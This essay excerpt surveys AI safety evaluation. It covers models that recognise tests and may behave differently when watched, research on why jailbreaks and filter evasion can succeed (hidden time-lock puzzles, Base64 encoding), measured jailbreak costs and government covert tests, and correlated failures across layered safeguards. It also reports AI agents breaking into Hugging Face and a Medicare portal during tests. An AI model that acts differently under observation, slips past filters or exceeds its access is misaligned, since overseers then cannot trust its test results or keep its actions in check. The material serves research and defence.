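Tests also differ from use if a model can recognise them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Test results may not predict how the model will behave in use if it behaves differently when it recognises a test, as some models did in the work by Schoen and colleagues that MIRI cited.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether conversations came from tests or real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored highest in its family: Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.89, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.87 and GPT-5.4 at 0.83. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well models would recognise tests unprompted, although a model could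 also have answered dishonestly.

How often a model recognises a test depends heavily on the test. According to Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch*, GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's usual tests as tests 99.72% of the time. When OpenAI replayed real conversations instead, the rate was 5.12%, about the same as the 5.38% at which the model mistook actual use for a test.

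A worst case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model fails at some rate when it takes a situation to be real, and never fails when it takes it to be a test. If it recognises a share $d$ of tests and mistakes a share $m$ of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is

$$\frac{1-m}{1-d}$$

times its failure rate in the tests. With GPT-5.2's figures, the usual tests would understate the failure rate by a factor of about 340, and the replayed conversations would give almost exactly the right rate.

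Real models seem to be much less extreme than this. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' stated awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on their behaviour. In May 2026, Anthropic also judged that the effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour appeared modest, but called the hints of evaluation awareness a trend worth watching.

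A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of conversations in the main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal activity indicated some suspicion that it was being tested. In June Anthropic described the rates of such suspicion in Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic still underestimates the problem.

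*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that, except in jailbreak tests, Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in real use, but warned that a model may recognise a test without saying so. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also said that evaluation awareness limited what its alignment tests could establish about Astra's behaviour elsewhere.

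Li and colleagues note that a model may also behave worse in a test than in deployment, because it thinks its actions in the test have no consequences. But they can have real consequences. During one evaluation, for example, OpenAI's long-horizon model published a result on GitHub.

Tests that replay real conversations are harder for models to recognise, but they can cover only tasks people already give them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details.

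### Watching real use

If tests can't reproduce every circumstance, developers can partly make up for this by looking for failures in real use, with actual users, languages and conversation lengths. OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy within two days of finishing its release, and it used real traffic to estimate the 65% reductions in failures with users in distress. Checking real use also gives a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test less opportunity to mislead its developer.

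A developer has to recognise a harm before it can fix it. Brooks repeatedly reported his experience in detail but received generic replies. Many users in his position would never realise that anything had gone wrong, and automated monitors have trouble finding such cases because they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a classifier caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 1% of all others, only about one flag in 110 would be correct.

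People outside OpenAI can do little to check what its monitoring finds. Georgetown Law objects that OpenAI did not explain in detail how it identified the troubling conversations and did not commit to regular updates. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

Closer monitoring would also mean reading more of what people write when they are most vulnerable. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. Some warning signs appear only across two conversations, so in May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious concerns from one conversation to another. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk. In OpenAI's own tests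 the summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes about a person's state of mind.

Monitoring also takes time. A harm that develops over three weeks of conversation can't show up in the first two days after a release. Repairs may then take much longer. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was researching how to carry protection over from one conversation to the next, and it announced the safety summaries about nine months later. During that time, a user could mention suicide in one conversation and ChatGPT could fail to take it into account in the next.

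## What changes when someone searches for the failure

Allan Brooks ran into ChatGPT's failure by accident, as most users do. A low failure rate protects people who aren't looking for failures, because few of their conversations trigger one. It does much less to stop someone who wants a harmful answer and keeps changing the request until the model provides one.

Users make such requests too, not only testers. The Next Web reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model, and that experts who examined some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts. Many of these users may only have been curious, but a developer has to plan for the few who intend harm.

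### Average use and chosen inputs

Let $q(x)$ be the share of ordinary use that consists of the input $x$, and let $p(x)$ be its elicitation probability, the chance that the model answers it harmfully. The average failure rate is

$$R = \sum_x q(x)\,p(x).$$

An input that ordinary people send once in a billion conversations adds at most one in a billion to $R$, even if the model answers it harmfully every time. But someone who knows that input can send it 1,000 times and get 1,000 harmful answers. The small $q(x)$ kept the average low, but it doesn't limit a searcher who chooses what to send. Their success depends on the highest $p(x)$ among the inputs they can find.

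The probability $p(x)$ needn't be high. If an input gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and each try costs a cent, the searcher will spend about $100 on average to get one. The main obstacle is that the developer may notice 10,000 copies of the same suspicious request.

The searcher also has to find an input that works. If a share $s$ of the inputs they might try would work, then by the rule of three, about $3/s$ independent attempts give them a 95% chance of at least one success.

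Repair still makes failures harder to find. A blind search takes $1/s$ attempts on average, where $s$ is the chance that a random attempt causes a failure, so fixing nine tenths of the inputs that cause failures makes the search ten times as long. But few people search blindly. They learn from refusals and adjust whatever nearly worked, so the same fixes may slow them down by much less than a factor of ten.

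A universal jailbreak works across a class of requests rather than just one, so whoever finds it can reuse it without searching again, or give it to people who could never have found it themselves.

### How long a prompt it takes

Several researchers have tried to prove that a successful input must exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one, $P_-$, and a well-behaved one, $P_+$:

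$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the badly behaved source's share before the model has read any prompt. Safety training can make $\alpha$ tiny but, by assumption, not zero.

A prompt changes the weights on the two sources, because the model continues a text to fit what it has read so far. Each sentence typical of the badly behaved source multiplies the odds in favour of that source by a factor whose natural logarithm averages at least $\beta$, a measure of how easily a reader could tell the two sources apart. If the odds start at about $\alpha$, they are roughly $\alpha e^{\beta n}$ after $n$ such sentences, and the badly behaved source becomes the more likely one once $n$ passes about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$.

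For the full theorem, Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the badly behaved source averages no better than some negative score $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. They prove that a prompt exists which brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$, and that its length in sentences is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right).$$

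Training a model to make a behaviour rarer only slightly lengthens the prompt needed to elicit it, because that length grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. From experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that $\ln(1/\alpha)$ was between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. Even with $\beta$ at 5, training that made the bad source 1,000 times less likely would lengthen the required prompt by only $\ln(1{,}000)/5$, or about 1.4 sentences. By their calculation, a developer who instead generated 1,000 answers each time and showed the user the best-behaved one would also add about 1.4 sentences.

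Researchers tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, using "agreeableness" as the behaviour. They couldn't extract the badly behaved source from a real model, so they trained a disagreeable copy to stand in for it. Prompts based on the theory made the original model disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what the formula predicted. Standing instructions to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

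Wolf and colleagues summarise the result as covering any behaviour that the model has some probability of showing, but the theorem also requires the behaviour to come from a badly behaved source within the model that a prompt can strengthen. If a model produced a harmful sentence at random one time in a million, regardless of what it had just read, no prompt could raise that probability. Real models do seem to contain something like such sources, such as the pattern for morally questionable characters that OpenAI found in GPT-4o, but this doesn't show that every dangerous behaviour comes from one.

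The theorem is also about a model with fixed weights and no filter around it. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory be a safeguard, but by their estimates the limit would have to be a handful of sentences, which would rule out most of what people use these models for.

### Filters weaker than the model

A developer can put a filter in front of the model to catch such prompts. Filters are usually much smaller than the model they protect, because they have to check every request using little compute. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can work. The proof depends on a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle.

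A time-lock puzzle is quick to make and slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver starts with a number $a$ and has to compute

$$a^{2^t} \bmod N,$$

where $N$ is the product of two large primes. The solver squares $a$, takes the remainder after dividing by $N$, squares that, and so on, $t$ times in a row. The person who made the puzzle knows the two primes and can use them to shorten the calculation. As far as anyone knows, nobody else can, even with many computers working at once.

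Ball and colleagues hide a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that takes time to solve, and hide the puzzle inside an innocent-looking request. They can do this because an innocent request can be worded in many ways, and the choice of wording can carry information, just as two spies might agree that "hello" and "hi" mean different things. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model doesn't. Without the solution, the filter can't distinguish the request from an innocent one, so it has to block both or let both through.

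The model in the proof has to be built to look for hidden puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but they say cryptographers have often seen artificial weaknesses turn into real ones. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had seemed only theoretical in contracts on the Ethereum network.

A milder version of the problem arises without anyone contriving it. In tests by Wei and colleagues, requests encoded in Base64 got past GPT-4's safety training, and a filter that couldn't read Base64 would have missed them too. A developer can teach the filter Base64, but a more capable model will tend to understand more codes and languages than a filter that is cheap to run.

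The proof doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that such a filter would itself need aligning, and that anyone who had one they trusted could use it in place of the model. That argument seems hasty for a company that already runs a large model, because having a second copy check a small share of suspicious requests might be well worth the money, even if neither copy is perfectly reliable. The proof also doesn't cover developers who look inside the model while it works. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come partly from inside the model, because no external filter will be enough.

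They also prove a theorem about filters that read the model's answers, and it applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. But it concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain clients. They note that if harm is easy to recognise in an answer, the filter is easy to build. An informed observer can recognise overt harm by definition, so the theorem does not rule out a good output filter for it, as long as the model answers in a form the filter can read.

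### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules will always leave some true statements unproved. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) applies this result to the guardrails around AI systems. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the paper in June 2026, after a peer-reviewed journal had published it. NIST described it as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

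The proof starts with the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite, since anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding some harmless words. Now choose a number $n$ and consider the following statement about a blocked prompt $x$:

$$\text{every program that outputs } x \text{ is longer than } n \text{ bits.}$$

Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement must be true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

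Suppose a checker could verify a proof of the statement for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that goes through all the blocked prompts and all possible proofs in order, stops at the first proof the checker accepts, and prints the prompt it is about. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program only needs to contain the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If $n$ is large, the program is much shorter than $n$ bits. But it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so no such proof can exist. (The same trick is behind the puzzle of "the smallest whole number that no phrase of under twenty words can name", which is itself a phrase of under twenty words.)

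This part of the argument closely follows a 1974 theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this doesn't follow. The statement that nobody can prove is about the length of programs that print $x$, not about whether $x$ is harmful, and every $x$ in the argument is a prompt that the policy already blocks.

A filter that refuses every prompt shows the gap in the proof of Vassilev's theorem. The filter has one rule and blocks infinitely many prompts, and every step of the proof applies to it. There are still true statements about program lengths that no checker can verify, but no prompt gets past the filter. A sound proof would need to exclude such useless filters by assuming that the guardrails let ordinary requests through. Ball and colleagues make this assumption, which is missing from Vassilev's theorem.

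Language models and safety classifiers don't work by proving things. A classifier can correctly block a prompt that nobody could prove harmful and let through one that is obviously harmful, so people have to measure how often it does each. A developer can find out how a model responds to a given prompt by running it and reading the answers, so that question is not undecidable.

Vassilev makes a better argument in passing, based on the ambiguity of language. A historian, a student of cryptography and a thief could all ask how people break the encryption that banks use. If they use the same words, a guardrail that receives only those words must treat them alike, so it will either help the thief or refuse the other two. This argument requires no advanced logic, and it explains why a developer can't eliminate misuse without also refusing some honest users.

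His conclusion may still be right in practice. But the best evidence for it is that testers keep finding jailbreaks.

### What an existence proof leaves out

Even a flawless proof that a jailbreak exists would say nothing about the cost of finding it. Anyone can break a typical modern encryption system by trying every key, and they are certain to succeed eventually. With a 128-bit key and a trillion guesses a second, it would take about five billion billion years on average. People trust their savings to such systems although a working key certainly exists. (Arvan's argument about tests has the same weakness, since the existence of a harmful rule that fits the evidence doesn't make it likely.)

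Cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts through good encryption systems without finding them. Language models have no comparable record of withstanding attack, and Wolf and colleagues calculated that a prompt of a few sentences can be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Such a prompt can still be very hard to find, because there are an enormous number of possible three-sentence prompts.

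Vassilev's proof does not show attackers how to find exploits, and he told NIST that defenders should aim, in practice, to make finding a new one cost more than attackers can afford. He recommends that developers keep searching for adversarial prompts and updating their guardrails, which is a form of debugging in which testers try to find failures before anyone else does.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

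The British government's AI Security Institute has been testing the safeguards of leading AI systems since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. Once jailbroken, the systems answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

AISI compared how hard it was to get two leading systems, released six months apart, to help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the testers had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

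This is impressive progress, but the comparison covers only two systems, so it doesn't show that the effort needed for a jailbreak rises 40-fold every six months. The figures are also a better measure of relative difficulty than of safety. If an expert charged $200 an hour, the first attack would have cost about $33 and the second about $1,400. The higher price might deter a teenager but not a well-funded group. AISI also notes that its measure records whether a model complies with a harmful request, not whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

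Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI found much less progress on others. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems. Even on well-defended systems, it was often much easier to get help with harms other than biological misuse, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the strength of the safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. If so, developers can't expect the problem to go away as models improve, but more work on safeguards can make attacks much harder.

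### A price in dollars

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) measures cost more directly. Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, broke known jailbreaks down into basic parts, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The researchers counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find one.

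| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every domain tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

The two strongest models cost at least 240 times as much to break as Grok 4.5. FAR.AI says that some of the attack components that worked on the weaker models were available on public forums, and that developers already know how to defend against every class of attack that succeeded. This suggests that the weaker models are cheap to break more because of a lack of investment in defences than because of a limit of the technology.

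The $14,000 figure is a lower limit. If someone spends $C$ dollars on independent attempts and none succeeds, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that a success costs more than $C/3$ on average. This limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind, and someone with a different method might succeed on the first day.

FAR.AI acknowledges that its researchers deliberately left out some attacks and that their estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort. When they added the skill of an experienced jailbreaker, who learns from what works, the number of universal jailbreaks for some models rose about tenfold. A test for universal jailbreaks can also miss a technique as narrow as the one Amazon's researchers used on Fable 5.

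An attacker can also choose the weakest model. If all four were equally useful for planning a cyberattack, the price of an attack would be $24, however much the other companies spent on safeguards. FAR.AI therefore stresses the weakest widely available model. This is right unless the attacker needs help that only the strongest models can give, in which case those models' safeguards still determine the price.

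### What repair does to the price

FAR.AI's figures are for finding a jailbreak. What each harmful answer costs depends also on how often the attacker can use the jailbreak before the developer blocks it. If it costs $F$ to find and works for $m$ requests, each of which costs $c$ to send, then the cost per harmful answer is

$$\frac{F}{m}+c.$$

Leaving out $c$, which is usually small, the two ends of FAR.AI's range give these costs:

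| Cost of finding the jailbreak | Blocked after 1 use | After 10 uses | After 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $58 | $58 | $5.80 | 6 cents |
| $14,000 | $14,000 | $1,400 | $14 |

If a developer notices and fixes a jailbreak after ten uses instead of 1,000, attackers spend 100 times as much effort per use, even though the jailbreak is no harder to find. Quick repair is therefore valuable even if attackers always find another way in. It most discourages people who need many harmful answers, such as those who mass-produce sexual deepfakes or fraudulent messages. Someone planning one catastrophic attack may need only a few answers, in which case nearly all the protection has to come from making jailbreaks hard to find (a high $F$).

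Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. AISI's expert broke the earlier system in ten minutes because somebody else had already done the work.

### The covert tests of 2026

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, stated in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that no current system was immune to misuse. In the spring of 2026, its investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT to find out what a determined person could get from ordinary chatbots. The results became public on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

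The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bombing and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid. All four at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards each time, and within 12 hours each chatbot had supplied information that could help with an attack. GAO withheld its prompts and methods, and didn't identify which chatbot did what in its detailed findings.

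GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable after consulting experts and visiting sites, but they contained mistakes. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) mentions roads in the wrong places on a map and high walls that a plan left out. MeriTalk reports that the investigators put the plans together themselves from the chatbots' answers, other sources and their own experience. So the tests don't show that someone relying on a chatbot alone would have produced a workable plan.

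Investigators tested each chatbot only once, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few tests for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the companies. Four successes out of four are still informative, because if investigators like these normally got through only half the time, they would have had about a 6% chance of succeeding in all four tests. And one success is enough to show that a chatbot's safeguards can fail against a determined person. Anthropic told GAO that it doesn't dispute this, AP reports.

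Anthropic also asked whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary web search. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its investigation. This gap is important because a jailbreak that produces only information already available in a library does little damage, however easy it is.

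The tests covered models available in the spring, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Google pointed out that it had since released newer models. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives, though nobody outside the company had verified this.

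Replaying the requests is a reasonable way to check a repair, but a poor test of what a searcher could do. The investigators had chosen each request in response to the older model's previous output. If Astra had refused, they would have tried something else. Only a new search against the new model could measure whether an attack took more effort than before.

Scripps News reports in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Keeping a jailbreak secret hides it from attackers, but developers need the details to fix it.

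GAO's 12 hours and AISI's seven aren't comparable. AISI timed experts searching for a single jailbreak that would work on many biological requests. GAO's figure is an upper limit on the time taken to gather the material for one plan. GAO also covered different subjects and used different models.

### Always breakable, or dearer to break

All this evidence can be read in two ways. The pessimistic reading is that testers with enough time and skill always get past the safeguards, so no amount of repair will make these systems secure. The optimistic reading is that developers are making it steadily harder to elicit the harms they care most about, and that enough difficulty will stop most attackers.

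The pessimistic reading is right about what has happened so far. AISI broke every system it tested, GAO succeeded all four times, and FAR.AI's failure to break two models shows only that they withstood one automated toolkit. Nobody has evidence of a widely used general-purpose model that resisted every serious attempt to break it. The proofs support the pessimistic reading less than they seem to. One applies to models with a particular structure, another applies to a model built for the purpose, and Vassilev's argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

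The evidence also supports the optimistic reading well, but for a much narrower range of cases. AISI's comparison concerned biological misuse, and FAR.AI found high costs for two of four models, in a few high-risk domains. Neither organisation has published a long series of measurements on the same subject with the same methods, so it isn't clear how fast the cost of an attack is rising. Attackers' tools may also be getting cheaper. FAR.AI's toolkit searches automatically, so its costs should fall with the price of running prompts.

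Progress in preventing biological weapons misuse may not carry over to other subjects. AISI points out that a kind of misuse is easier to defend against when few legitimate requests resemble it. Few people need detailed help with a dangerous pathogen, so a developer can set a very strict filter without bothering many users. A similar filter for computer security would hinder many people doing their jobs, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did to some extent.

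Harmful behaviour is easy to get from a model whose weights are public, and this is likely to remain true. AISI found that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any filter that comes with it. The developer can't patch copies that others have already downloaded. Because building a model with any given capability keeps getting cheaper, AISI expects strong safeguards on the leading systems to delay cheap access to a dangerous capability, perhaps long enough for others to prepare, but not to prevent it.

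## Whether the damage from remaining failures can be limited

Some researchers accept that some harmful behaviour will get past every test and repair. They think the main defence should be preparation, which strong safeguards give time for, so that this behaviour does little damage.

If people use a system $N$ times, it fails with probability $p$ each time, and a failure does $L$ worth of damage on average, then the expected damage is $NpL$. Halving the average damage per failure therefore reduces expected damage as much as halving the failure rate, and it is sometimes much easier. When the failure rate falls as $c/t$, where $t$ is the amount of use, a developer needs ten times as much use to cut the rate to a tenth. But the owner of a shopping agent can cut the most the agent can waste to a tenth just by lowering the limit on its payment card.

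### Defences beyond the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in full in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Vassilev, they argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model lacks, since a criminal after an employee's password and an honest salesperson may both ask for a persuasive email. They would therefore put the main defences where the attack arrives: email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training.

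These defences work whichever model wrote the email, including a downloaded one that its developer can no longer patch. They also work against failures that nobody has found yet.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the wider strategy resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". It includes early warning systems, incident reporting rules, whistleblower protections, and avoiding dependence on a single model. If many products use the same model, one weakness exposes all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s.

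Resilience works best when an attacker still has several steps to complete after getting help from a model. Somebody who wants to make a biological weapon has to buy materials and equipment, and suppliers can screen the orders. But when a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, the answer reaches the teenager directly, with no filter or supplier in between. Family, friends and doctors may be able to help, but often they don't know about the conversation.

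In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier adjustments were painful. After the first internet worms, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They say governments have invested so little in resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a government can restrict a company by executive order. Resilience, their preferred strategy, therefore depends on the kind of policymaking they think the US government does badly.

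### What three safeguards are worth

Developers can also limit damage through defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists this as a core principle. The paper compares it with nuclear safety, where operators need surveillance and emergency plans as well as a reliable power station. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers of safeguards but nobody says how much each one helps.

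Suppose three safeguards each miss 1% of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, the chance that an attempt gets past all three is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001,$$

or one in a million. If all three miss the same attempts, the chance is one in 100, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

Even a small overlap makes a large difference. Suppose a fixed share of each safeguard's misses are attempts that all three miss, and the safeguards otherwise fail independently:

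| Share of each safeguard's misses that all three have in common | Attempts that get past all three, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | about 11 |
| 1% | about 101 |
| 10% | about 1,000 |
| All | 10,000 |

With a 10% overlap, nearly everything that gets through comes from the shared cases, so a fourth safeguard that also misses those cases would hardly help.

Safeguards can overlap like this even if the teams that build them never speak to each other. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a newly built safeguard misses a particular attempt. Some attempts are harder to recognise than others, so $\theta$ varies. The chance that two separately built safeguards both miss a random attempt is

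$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

which is larger than the product of their miss rates whenever the difficulty varies at all. For example, suppose safeguards miss 90% of the hardest 1% of attempts and 0.1% of the rest. Each safeguard then misses about 1% overall, but about 0.73% of attempts get past three of them.

Checking for such overlap takes many attempts. A developer can measure a 1% miss rate with a few thousand attempts on each safeguard, but by the rule of three, showing that the whole stack misses fewer than one in a million takes about three million attempts without a miss. Testing the safeguards separately and multiplying their miss rates is valid only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the equivalent assumption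 for software at very high levels of reliability.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. Engineers used to hope that separately written versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

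Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. They counted a test as a failure if any of the version's 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

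Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot to check for 180. About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The second explanation is worrying for defence in depth, because debugging each safeguard separately could leave behind the faults they share.

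The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that using multiple versions may be less reliable than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests, but they did not conclude that it is useless.

### Shared errors among AI systems

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using various models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs had the same geometrical error. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they tried the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller one is sometimes enough.

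Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three that used the majority answer. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and discarding it would have lowered the average to about 173 without any voting. Some groups failed 419 times because two programs with the same error outvoted the third.

A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), also found a modest gain. Combining five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, but still far more than chance would produce.

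Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A developer who uses one leading model to check another should therefore expect the two to share some errors.

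Shared errors weaken a vote more than a series of safeguards, because a single safeguard can be enough to stop an action. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Letting any one checker block an action would take advantage of these differences between models, but every checker's false positives would also block actions.

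*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports that two AI checkers that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions by agents together missed 5.2%, rather than the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The errors of a set of fixed rules and an AI checker were close to independent. A developer will therefore often gain more from adding a different kind of safeguard than from adding a second AI checker. For example, a spending limit doesn't interpret language, so wording that fools two AI checkers has no effect on it. But Yang didn't test the combinations against a deliberate search for something that gets past every safeguard.

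### Three incidents by date

Fixing a failure after it happens limits the damage only if somebody discovers it while there is still damage to prevent. Three sets of incidents in 2026, all during developers' own tests, show how long discovery can take.

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents working on evaluation tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

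| Incident | When it happened | When the developer discovered it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | 24 September |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |

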